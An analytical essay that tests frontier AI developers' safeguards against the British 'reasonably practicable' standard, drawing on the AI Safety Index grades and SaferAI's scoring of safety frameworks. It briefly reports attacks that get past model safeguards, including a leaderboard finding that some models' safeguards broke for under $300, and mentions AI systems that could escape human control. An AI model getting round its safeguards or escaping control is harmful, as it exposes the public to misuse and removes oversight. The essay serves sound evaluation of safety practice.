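# Do frontier AI developers' safeguards, taken together, fall short of what is practicable?

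## What a finding against the whole industry has to show

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. These models write software, answer questions in biology and chemistry, and carry out long tasks on their own. The same abilities could help someone make a weapon or hack into a power grid. Developers use safeguards to make such harm less likely or less severe. These include technical measures, such as filters that block dangerous requests and data centres secured against theft, and organisational ones, such as a risk officer who does not report to the people selling the product.

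Critics, including some employees of these companies, think that no leading developer protects the public as well as it reasonably could. They point to low grades in outside assessments, models poorly guarded against theft, and attacks that get past the safeguards. The critics have to show that each developer could reasonably have done more, since any company can do more, even if only by shutting down. British safety law has had a test for how much is enough since 1949. The test is convenient to use here because judges and inspectors developed it for hazardous businesses whose owners often know more about the hazard than anyone judging them.

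### The test from the coal mines

The test for what is "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a decision of the Court of Appeal of England and Wales. A widow sued after part of an underground roadway gave way and killed her husband. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. CASCAIDr's summary of the case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), explains that an owner in breach could escape liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to avoid the breach. Lord Justice Asquith held that this phrase is narrower than "physically possible". The owner has to weigh the risk against the sacrifice in money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a measure only if the sacrifice is in gross disproportion to the risk.

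The owner has to prove that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk, so the widow did not have to show that propping the roof was worth the price. *ALARP "at a glance"*, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains how this differs from an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which recommends a measure only if the benefits exceed the costs. ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", is the trade's name for the same test. It requires the duty holder (whoever owes the legal duty) to adopt a measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate, so a measure can cost more than it is worth and still be required. HSE gives two deliberately extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five staff bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not.

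UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline industry document that summarises HSE's view, writes the test as an inequality. In slightly fuller notation, a duty holder may omit a measure only if

C > D × (p₀ − p₁) × H

where C is the cost of the measure, p₀ and p₁ are the chances of the harm without it and with it, and H is the size of the harm. The product (p₀ − p₁) × H is the expected harm avoided. D is the disproportion factor, which is at least one and rises with the risk: UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020) quotes the court in *Edwards* to the effect that the greater the risk, the less weight cost carries. HSE, in its principles for cost-benefit analysis, offers no algorithm for deciding when a disproportion is gross, and it does not accept such an analysis as the sole argument for leaving a measure out. Anyone who finds the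 test too hard on business can set D to one, which gives ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A measure that survives there survives at every higher value. What to put in for the probabilities when nobody has yet seen the harm is a harder matter, and a later objection turns on it.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, reduces all this to two questions for the duty holder: what more could be done, and why not do it? This suggests a fair way to divide the burden in a public argument too. Whoever accuses an industry has to name a measure and say what it would achieve, and then the developers, who hold the cost figures, have to say why they leave it out. ONR does not accept "We cannot afford it" as an answer, since it holds every duty holder to the same standard whatever its resources, but it does count profit lost through a measure as part of the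 sacrifice.

The "reasonably practicable" test has only limited legal force over AI developers, so it serves here as a standard for comparison, and a developer that fails it may not have broken the law. The general duties in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 cover the safety of the public as well as staff, and ONR notes that they apply to all employers in Great Britain, which would include a developer with a London office. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that *Edwards* was a civil injury claim older than the Act, but according to the textbook chapter *Reasonably practicable*, the older cases still influence how lawyers read the phrase. The minutes of an HSE board meeting (2026) record that duty holders must manage the risks in their workplaces, including those from using AI. That concerns a business that installs an AI system, such as a warehouse,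 rather than the company that releases the model. Whether the general duty would cover a stranger's misuse of a released model is an open question of law, and much of the industry is outside Britain.

### Good practice and common practice

Inspectors usually compare what a firm does with "relevant good practice" instead of doing the calculation. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines this as the standards that HSE has judged and recognised as satisfying the law in a particular kind of case. The sources include official codes, published standards and guidance from trade bodies. An industry's unwritten practice may also qualify, but HSE first checks whether it takes proper account of the risks and the cost of reducing them, and whether it deals with hazards at their source where it can and relies as little as possible on people following procedures. Firms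 need not follow best practice, which ONR says goes beyond what the law requires.

Without a regulator's judgement, good practice would simply be whatever firms in an industry normally do, and the industry as a whole could never fall short of it. If no mine in a country propped its roofs, an unpropped roof would be good practice there. Frontier AI is rather exposed to this problem because there are few firms, their habits are new, and each firm writes its own safety framework (its published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit catastrophic risks from its models). When several of them do the same thing, that shows what is customary, but not that anyone independent has weighed the custom against the risk.

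Regulators recognise that following good practice may not be enough. ONR describes relevant good practice as a policy concept with no basis in legislation. It says the concept is less helpful in novel circumstances, where it is usually only a starting point. For a new technology with no established practice, HSE expects firms to follow whatever good practice exists and then ask what more they could do, with a presumption that they will do it. Established practice can also miss the main hazard. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a since-withdrawn HSE guide for inspectors of major hazards, says that most guidance for onshore industries did not deal adequately with risks to the public.

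Spaceflight is perhaps the closest comparison, because it is also a young industry with few operators and few established standards. Under the UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP*, a licence applicant who cannot rely on recognised standards must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The regulator also checks that the applicant started from the safest option rather than the cheapest.

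The opposite mistake is to treat the most careful firm's practice as the legal minimum. HSE lists this as a fallacy about ALARP. Some employers go beyond good practice because they want to be the best at everything or have made an agreement with their staff, but that does not mean others must do the same.

### Three claims that sound alike

"The industry does not do enough" can mean at least three things. Suppose there are four developers. Ash guards its model weights very well but has poor request filters. (Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.) Birch has excellent filters and weak security. Cedar is middling at both and is the only one with an independent risk officer. Dogwood has none of these things.

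Dogwood's case establishes a *shortfall of some firms*, meaning that some developers do less than their peers already do. Comparing developers is enough to prove this, and it can be true even if the others do everything they should.

Without Dogwood, each of the three remaining firms still lacks a measure that another of them has. This is a *shortfall of every firm against its peers*. Proving it requires checking every firm, including the best. A ranking is not enough, since the top firm may be ahead on every count. Criticising the firms for the shortfall also requires showing that each missing measure is reasonably practicable for the firm that lacks it, given HSE's warning about copying the most careful employer.

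Finally, suppose one imaginary firm combined the best safeguards of every developer: Ash's security, Birch's filters and Cedar's risk officer. There is a *shortfall of the whole industry* only if even this firm would omit some measure that passes the test. This is by far the hardest claim to prove, because the easiest evidence, that a competitor already takes the measure, is unavailable by definition. The arithmetic is also less favourable. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the 2001 statement of how the regulator makes decisions, normally starts the comparison from the present situation. For the pooled firm, that means the risk left over once everybody's best measures are in place, so p₀ is already lower and another layer of the same kind reduces the risk by less. This disadvantage does not apply to a measure that closes a route the pooled safeguards leave open.

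Each of these claims needs largely separate proof. Every firm could lag behind its peers in some respect even if the firms' combined safeguards included everything practicable. All the firms could also have identical safeguards, so that none lagged behind another, and still be negligent. The complaint that no leading company protects the public as well as it reasonably could is true if the claim about peers holds and the missing measures are practicable. It is also true if the claim about the whole industry holds. But the remedies differ, because in the peer case the developers could fix the problem by copying one another.

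### Unsafe, but doing all that is practicable

ONR says a risk can be unacceptable even when the duty holder has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE gives the example of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that passes straight from solid to vapour. Exposure was so hard to control, and the disease so severe, that Britain banned its manufacture and use in 1967. A factory might have taken every practicable precaution and still have given its workers cancer. Conversely, a risk too small to interest an inspector much can fail the test of reasonable practicability because somebody has not fitted a cheap guard.

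A safeguard's failure shows only that the safeguard is inadequate. If nobody knows how to build a better filter, a developer that uses the one it has does not fall short of what is practicable. Any complaint against the developer would be about releasing the model at all.

A developer can always choose not to release a model. If that counted as one more practicable measure, every intolerable risk would also be a failure to do what is practicable, and the distinction between the two could disappear. British practice mostly keeps them separate. In *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn guide for sites with major accident hazards, HSE tells operators to list what more they could do and expects only a minority to find nothing short of shutting the plant. HSE treats a ban as a separate decision, for risks that no reasonable measure can reduce to a tolerable level. Short of stopping,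 an AI developer can delay a release, restrict it to vetted customers or withhold one dangerous ability. These are measures in the ordinary sense, and their main cost is lost profit. So even if nobody knows how to build a better filter, there may be more that developers could practicably do.

### What shows that a measure is practicable

The most direct proof that a measure is practicable is that another developer already uses it. This shows that the measure is technically possible and that at least one company in the same business could afford it. The measure may still not suit a developer with a different product. For example, a filter that runs on the company's own servers is no use for a model that anyone can download and alter.

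A safeguard's use in another industry is less direct evidence that it is practicable for AI developers, but it can support a claim against all of them at once. When a hazard has no good practice of its own, HSE looks to good practice from comparable circumstances, provided that it transfers directly or with suitable changes. The same document illustrates the limit with the example that nobody expects furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicine factory. So the argument needs a similar hazard as well as a working example. Guarding a valuable secret against spies is much the same problem in a defence firm and an AI firm, but testing a reactor design may have less in common with testing a model.

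A published standard is strong evidence of what is practicable if its drafters weighed cost and feasibility and others have met it. If it describes an ideal level of protection that no one has reached at a tolerable cost, it shows what would be safe but not whether that level is practicable.

If a developer leaves a problem alone for a year and then fixes it within two weeks of an incident, it is hard to argue that the fix was impracticable earlier. But the developer may have learned something from the incident, and HSE accepts that new knowledge about a hazard changes what is reasonably practicable. The quick fix therefore counts against the developer only if the risk was already foreseeable and the measure had not become much cheaper in the meantime.

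The table sets the kinds of evidence usually brought against the developers beside the claims they could support.

| Evidence | Claim it could support | What it needs besides |
|---|---|---|
| Low grades for every firm in outside assessments | Shortfall of some firms; of the whole industry only at a stretch | Grading criteria that are themselves practicable |
| Written commitments compared with the best found at any peer | Shortfall of every firm against its peers | Reason to think each firm could adopt what it lacks |
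| Model weights guarded below published security levels | Shortfall of the whole industry | A higher level attainable without gross disproportion |
| Attacks that get past the safeguards of leading models | Inadequacy; a shortfall only in some cases | A better defence already known and affordable in the sense of the test |
| Warnings from company staff | Any of the three, depending on what the warning specifies | A named measure that the company could have taken |

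## Reading the grades in the AI Safety Index

The low grades that critics cite come mainly from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card on large AI companies. The institute is an American nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technologies. No company scored above a C+ in the Summer 2026 edition, published in July. The press treated this as a judgment on the whole industry, as in AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026). The grades support some complaints against the industry, but nobody asked the reviewers whether a better grade was reasonably practicable, so readers have to work that out from the details.

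### How a company gets its grade

The index covers nine companies. The institute chose them by their rank on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, by their continued investment, and by region, so that North America, Europe and Asia each have at least one. It kept DeepSeek although the company had no model in the top ten at the time. Some of the nine are therefore not quite at the frontier, and their failing grades are weaker evidence that the leading developers fall short.

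The Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains. Most of it came from public documents, such as research papers, news reports and the technical reports that developers publish with their models. The institute also sent each company a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each domain they covered. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

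The experts graded each company against fixed descriptions rather than against the other companies, so all nine could have earned an A. None of the descriptions mentions cost. For safety frameworks, a C means a basic framework that lacks clear thresholds or detail on governance, and an A means a comprehensive one with strong accountability.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
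|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
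| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Current harms" covers safety benchmark scores, privacy, serious incidents and military use. "Existential safety" covers preparation for future AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities and escape human control.

The institute evidently rounds grades down. On its scale a C+ is worth 2.3 and a B- 2.7, and a company gets a grade only if its score reaches that value. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 points and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. If scores were rounded to the nearest grade, both would have received the higher grade, and xAI and DeepSeek would have received a D-. The claim that no company received a grade above C+ is correct, but it would be false under that rounding method.

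Rounding may also explain two slips in the report. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, no company exceeds a C- on existential safety. In both the score table and the chapter on that domain, however, the top grade is a D+, shared by Anthropic and OpenAI, while Google DeepMind gets a D and everyone else an F. The summary is therefore true only in the sense that a D+ does not exceed a C-. An average just under 1.7 would become a D+ if rounded down and a C- if rounded to the nearest letter grade. Similarly, OpenAI's 2.28 is a C+ in one sentence of the results chapter but a C in the table.

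### Who sets the questions and who marks

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the subject it grades. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), which announced the index's previous edition, mentions the institute's call for a ban on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) until it is controllable and has public support. In February 2026 the institute began a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. It is open about wanting the index to create "reputational pressure" on companies.

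Some of this has got into the indicators. Two of the ten under information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed the statement on superintelligence, neither of which makes a model safer. If the experts weighted all ten equally, going from no credit to full credit for the endorsement would add about 0.07 to a company's overall score, enough to lift Anthropic to a B-. But this kind of bias cannot explain why the grades are low in general, because information sharing is the best domain for each of the three leading companies, and dropping it would lower their averages.

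A similar objection applies to the panel. David Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk, Sneha Revanur runs a group that advocates AI regulation, and Stuart Russell has been a prominent critic of the companies for years. The Future of Life Institute chose the seven panellists from universities and nonprofits for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Engineers from the companies would have had a more obvious conflict. Still, people who specialise in a risk tend to be those who worry about it, and a panel with a few informed sceptics might have given different grades.

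The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot check whether one harsh grade pulled down a domain's average. If four of five experts give a domain a C and the fifth gives it an F, the F lowers the average by 0.4 points. Readers cannot tell that case from one where all five agreed on a grade between a C and a D+. Academics may grade companies they work with more frankly if their grades are confidential, but the institute could publish the grades without the names.

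### Silence and secrecy

A company's grade also depends on how much it discloses. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. It could not assess what companies spend on protecting their model weights, for example, because they rarely disclose it. A developer that had excellent security but disclosed little about it would get no credit for it. Grades can also be too high, since the institute had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful.

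The usual reply is that the public has no reason to trust a safeguard it cannot see. Four companies also ignored a survey that gave them a chance to correct the record. Marking companies down for undisclosed safeguards is a reasonable way to assign the burden of proof, and it matches the rule in *Edwards*, but it is a worse way to measure danger. The low grades of the Chinese companies in particular rest partly on missing documents, and the institute says that China's system of filings and state standards gives companies less reason to publish voluntary commitments. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reasonably treats the index as a guide to how companies are governed rather than to how safe their products are.

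### Comparing the editions

Reading a trend into the grades is risky because both the companies and the questions have changed. The first edition, in November 2024, covered six companies. Hardin (2025), in *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review*, lists seven for the summer of 2025, including DeepSeek. The addition of Alibaba Cloud brought the total to eight that winter, and Mistral brought it to nine in 2026. Every edition has had six domains, but the latest adds two indicators under current harms, one on how companies respond to serious incidents and one on military use. Robert Trager, an Oxford specialist in AI governance, also joined the panel.

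Between the winter and summer editions, OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, Z.ai from a D to a D-, and xAI and DeepSeek from a D to an F. Meta rose from a D to a D+. OpenAI's lower grade is weak evidence that the company became less careful, because it is only 0.02 points below the cutoff for a C+ and one of the new indicators covers incidents such as the lawsuits over users' suicides. xAI's fall is larger, but xAI did not answer the survey, for the first time since the first edition. The reviewers' complaint that four leading companies weakened earlier pledges to pause development is better evidence of a decline, because anyone can compare the old and new documents.

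In early December 2026, the Future of Life Institute's home page still listed the summer edition of the index as the latest. That edition's grades describe the companies as of the start of June.

### What low grades for everyone can show

The index leaves little doubt that some firms do less than their peers. Z.ai and Mistral both signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges from a 2024 summit in Seoul that include publishing a safety framework. Neither has published one, though Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have. There is no obvious reason why Mistral could not do the same.

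The domain grades are much less useful for showing that every firm lags behind its peers, because Anthropic has the best grade, or shares it, in all six domains. Seeing what Anthropic lacks requires more detailed scores, which the Future of Life Institute provides for whistleblowing policies, rating 29 provisions from 0 to 10. Anthropic came first with an average of 5.7, just ahead of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. But it got no points for promising to acknowledge a report within seven days, where only OpenAI scored, or for training its staff, where only Meta did. Anthropic was the only company with full marks for letting anonymous staff and investigators write to each other.

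A policy that combined the best provision from any company on each point would score about 7.8 by the institute's method. Most of these provisions require very few resources, so this is fair evidence that each company omits something practicable that a peer already does. The main weakness of this evidence is that the institute gave a zero wherever it found no information, and a company may do more than it discloses.

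Even the combined policy would have gaps. No company scored anything for measuring how well its whistleblowing system works or for having outsiders certify it. The institute points out that Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens are more open about their systems and publish yearly statistics on them. AI companies could presumably do the same, so this is a shortfall of the whole industry, though a rather small one.

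A more important gap is in the tests that companies run to find out whether a model is dangerous. The reviewers found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of these tests. Outside review seems practicable. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed an Illinois law, SB 315, that will require independent audits of large developers, and a company that supports such a law can hardly maintain that the audit is impossible or ruinous. It may still be unwilling to have one before the law requires the same of its competitors.

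None of this follows from the top grade of C+ alone. An industry doing everything practicable could still get that grade from very demanding graders, and the institute has never tested whether a company could get an A. The experts do give some good marks, such as Anthropic's B+ for information sharing and B for governance. Existential safety lowers the leaders' averages most, and it is doubtful that any company could do well in that category.

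### Which recommendations are practicable

The index also includes recommendations for each company, which the Future of Life Institute introduces as ways to improve a company's score with "relatively modest effort". They would be strong evidence of practicability if all of them took only modest effort, but the institute gives no cost estimates, and the recommendations range from publishing a document to restoring a promise to stop work.

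| Recommendation | Addressed to | Reason to think it practicable | Main cost or doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a whistleblowing policy | Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | Anthropic and OpenAI publish theirs | Very little |
| Publish a full safety framework | Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral | Five competitors have done so | Staff time, and more to keep to it |
| Appoint an executive risk officer and accept independent audits | Google DeepMind | Anthropic has a responsible officer and commits to outside review in some cases | Fees, and access to secrets |
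| Assess the risks of internal use before staff use a model widely | OpenAI | Outside testers already test the models, only later | Delay |
| End the leadership's power to override the safety advisory group | OpenAI | It needs no new technology | Executives lose the final say on a release |
| Use measurable danger thresholds | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta | xAI has numerical thresholds for a few risks | For many risks nobody knows the right number |
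| Restore commitments to pause | Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Both companies once made them | Possibly very large, and dependent on competitors |

The first two are practicable however the test is read. The audit and the earlier assessment of internal use probably are too, and they matter more because they affect what a company learns about a dangerous model and when. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing of a model finished only after a period of broad internal use. If the testing had to finish first, the company would lose some weeks of work with the new model. That is a sacrifice, but it does not look grossly disproportionate if the tests are worth doing at all.

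Measurable thresholds are harder to judge, because a threshold is useful only if it tracks the danger and somebody has to act when it is crossed. xAI set numerical thresholds, but the reviewers thought they had little effect because nothing in the company's procedures connects crossing one to a decision about release. xAI's framework got a D.

The low grades for existential safety are a different matter. The Future of Life Institute expects companies to have "credible, detailed agendas that are highly likely to solve" the problem of controlling superintelligence very soon. It looked for a numerical limit on the risk of losing control at the nine companies and found none. Russell, quoted by Cumming, wants proof that the yearly risk is no more than one in a hundred million, a figure he takes from the requirements for nuclear reactors. Nobody has shown how to prove any such limit for an AI system,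 and the institute does not claim that a company could do so by trying harder.

A D+ here mainly reflects that the problem is unsolved, which is a reason for alarm but does not show that Anthropic or OpenAI left out a practicable measure. The natural conclusion, and the institute's own position, is that companies should not build such systems yet. That bears on whether to ban the systems rather than on which precautions are missing.

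The companies graded F in the same domain are easier to criticise, because the domain also covers safety research and help for outside researchers, which companies can plainly provide. By the institute's count, Anthropic published 46 pieces of relevant research between 2023 and May 2026, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28 and Meta nine. xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral published none. Any of these four could have done some research, although a smaller company could not be expected to match Anthropic.

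### Other ratings of the companies

Other projects have rated the same companies on narrower questions. Stanford researchers published a transparency index in 2023 and 2024, SaferAI scores the companies' written safety frameworks, and AI Lab Watch, a one-man project by Zach Stein-Perlman, tracked their safety work until September 2025. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI and AI Lab Watch as sources for its index, so their agreement with the index is weaker evidence than it appears.

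Ratings based on testing the models are more independent, and one of them is less favourable to Google than the index is. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to break the safeguards of four models. The safeguards on the Anthropic and OpenAI models held, while those on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 each broke for under $300. The index places Google DeepMind close behind OpenAI and far ahead of xAI, and gives both Google DeepMind and OpenAI a C for current harms. The two results are compatible because resistance to attack is only a small part of the index's 37 indicators, and the index covered an earlier OpenAI model. A company can therefore get a respectable grade even if its product has weak safeguards.

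The two kinds of rating agree better at the bottom of the table. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that models with downloadable weights did worst in a tracker of how models behave when acting on their own as agents. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral release such models, and all four are in the lower part of the index. Missing documents account for much of their low grades there, so it is useful that some evidence from models' behaviour points the same way.

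## Comparing written commitments with the best of their peers

SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies provision by provision. Its study is the most direct evidence that every developer lags behind its peers, although it covers only written commitments.

The frameworks are similar enough to compare. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most of them cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced hacking, and models that act on their own. They differ in how they define risk levels, how often the company tests its models, and what it promises to do about a dangerous one. Some companies mention only pausing development, while others also mention deleting the model's weights.

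### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve companies that had published a framework, as they had promised at the Seoul summit: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Six other signatories had published nothing, so the averages leave them out.

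The study uses 65 criteria, adapted for AI from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They fall into four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification covers how a company finds out what could go wrong. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it accepts and how it measures that risk. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

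The assessment scores twelve companies on 65 criteria, giving 780 scores. A company gets 0% for a criterion that its framework does not mention, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary provision, with further steps at 25%, 75% and 90%. A provision worded "we may" scores lower than one worded "we will". One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency. The published results include a quotation and a reason for each score, over 100,000 words in all, so readers who disagree with a score can at least see the basis for it.

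Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, got 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. Cohere was last with 8%, and the median was 18%. An imaginary company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each criterion would score 54%, the "peer ceiling".

| Dimension | Median | Best single company | Peer ceiling | Ceiling minus median |
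|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% | 55 points |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% | 33 points |
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% | 31 points |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% | 22 points |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% | 36 points |

The study's abstract and executive summary give the overall ceiling as 51%, which seems to be a mistake. The summary uses 28%, OpenAI's own score, as the ceiling for risk analysis. The detailed results give 39% instead, which makes the overall ceiling 54%.

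### How the peer ceiling works

The invented firms Ash, Birch and Cedar can show how the calculation works. Suppose there are only two criteria, with equal weight.

| | Security of model weights | Request filters | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Birch | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| Cedar | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Peer ceiling | 90% | 75% | 82.5% |

A ranking would show a three-way tie and no laggards. The ceiling takes Ash's 90% for security and Birch's 75% for filters and averages them, which shows that each firm could gain 32.5 points by copying the others. In symbols, the ceiling is the sum over all criteria of

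weight of the criterion × highest score any firm got on it.

The ceiling cannot be lower than the best firm's score, and the two are equal only if one firm leads or ties on every criterion. That is very unlikely with twelve companies and 65 criteria, so it means little that even Anthropic is below the ceiling. The size of the gap and the provisions that account for it matter more.

The method also tends to set the ceiling slightly too high. Any 780 judgments will contain some errors, and taking the highest of twelve scores tends to select those where the scorer was too generous.

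### From each company to the ceiling

Anthropic is 20 points below the ceiling, OpenAI 21, Meta 33, Google DeepMind 34 and xAI 38. But on 16 of the 65 criteria, the ceiling is set by a company outside this group, and some of those companies are not close peers of these five. Amazon, for example, has the best provisions on security. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leading developers could learn from such companies, but also that ambitious promises may be easier to publish for a company with less capable models, because it is under less pressure to carry them out.

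The objection is fair, but the gap remains. The published scores of the five leading developers alone give a ceiling of roughly 48%, still 14 points above Anthropic's score. Each of the five also has at least one weak or missing provision on which another scored well.

| Developer | Provision | Its score | Best score among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Committee that advises management on risk decisions | 10% | OpenAI, 90% |
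| OpenAI | Executive risk officer | 0% | Anthropic, 75% |
| Google DeepMind | Involvement of outside auditors | 10% | Anthropic, 75% |
| Meta | Board committee that oversees risk decisions | 0% | OpenAI, 90% |
| xAI | Testing thorough enough to match what an attacker could get out of the model | 0% | OpenAI, 90% |

Most of these are arrangements of people and meetings. They require spending on salaries and fees and limit executives' freedom to decide alone, and a direct competitor has already accepted them. That burden hardly seems grossly disproportionate to the risks these companies describe in their own frameworks. The testing costs more, but OpenAI's framework shows that a developer can at least commit to it. So the study gives good support to the claim that every leading developer falls short of its peers, if the claim is limited to written commitments.

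A company that copied a peer would not always reach a high standard. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about training and releasing models, so it is unclear whether the officer's role is to challenge those decisions or to make them. OpenAI's leadership can override its advisory committee, the Safety Advisory Group.

Governance has the largest gap. Google DeepMind (12%), Meta (15%) and xAI (16%) all score below the median of 20%. The leading developers also have the least excuse here, because board risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors already have a long history in banking, nuclear power and aviation. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance may be weak because developers have not adopted existing practices, whereas risk analysis may be weak because good methods may not exist yet.

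### From the ceiling to full marks

The 46 points between the ceiling and 100% would be evidence against the whole industry if a developer could practicably get full marks, but the study does not establish that one could. It calls its criteria "aspirational" and says that they describe neither current nor achievable practice in the industry. Percentages like these also depend heavily on which criteria are scored. In an older exercise, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored companies against 42 policies from *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, a British government paper, and found that none met more than 82% of them. The difference in criteria could account for most of the gap between that figure and 34%.

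Other industries' practices transfer to AI better in some of the study's four dimensions than in others. Governance practices transfer most easily, but the ceiling there is already 75%, so the industry as a whole has relatively little left to add. Risk analysis has the most room for improvement, with a ceiling of 39%, but the older industries' methods are least certain to work there. The pattern is the same within risk treatment. The ceiling is 74% for guarding a model against theft, where companies can borrow from ordinary cybersecurity, but only 40% for preventing its misuse and 38% for showing that a model will not itself cause harm, which is largely an unsolved research problem.

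The 46 points therefore do not measure negligence. It is more useful to check, for each of the weakest items, whether the companies could have done it anyway.

*Searching for unknown risks.* Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% for looking for new kinds of danger before releasing a model, and none scored more than 10%. The frameworks list known categories, such as biological weapons, and the tests cover those categories. A company can do better by letting testers explore a model without telling them what to look for. Anthropic described such work in 2022, and an early version of OpenAI's framework promised a dedicated effort to identify new categories of risk. A company that made this promise can hardly call the work impracticable, so the whole industry probably falls short here. Meta partly compensates with a process for finding new risks after release.

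*Stating a risk tolerance.* A risk tolerance is the most risk a company will accept, such as a less than 1% chance per year of causing over $500 million in damage. No company scored above 22% for setting one. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it does not say what chance of such harm it would accept. Any company could write down a number, but showing that it stays below that number is harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that the field lacks clear methods for defining acceptable risk or linking it to what a model can do. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that companies have failed to take a practicable measure.

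The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic scored above 25%. Since Anthropic has such an officer, this mostly shows that the other developers lag behind a peer. The gap for the industry as a whole is smaller, in that no developer has a risk officer who is clearly separate from the people making the decisions.

Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored 0% on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its internal audit covers its framework, though it is unclear whether the auditors examine AI risks or only paperwork. The comparison with other industries seems sound here. Internal auditors check whether a company follows its own procedures and whether those procedures work, and the first task is much the same in an AI company as in a bank. Even the combined best practice of the twelve companies falls short on internal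 audit, and fixing this does not require a scientific breakthrough.

Another item of this sort in the study gets little attention. All twelve companies scored 0% for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators write about their models. A company could make that promise in one sentence. The promise could be awkward if an evaluator's report contained instructions for making a weapon, but an exception for dangerous details would solve that.

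### Promises and conduct

A company may do more or less than it promises in its framework. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 0% for encouraging staff to speak up, although its whistleblowing policy came close to Anthropic's in the AI Safety Index. They probably gave 0% because they read only the frameworks, and Google keeps the policy elsewhere. Part of the gap between companies' scores therefore reflects where they write down their policies.

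Other companies do less than they promise. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the customary report on a model's tests, although its framework said it would share test results. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study that found companies had been inconsistent in keeping earlier voluntary promises. They did best on watermarking and similar ways of showing where content came from, and worst on securing model weights.

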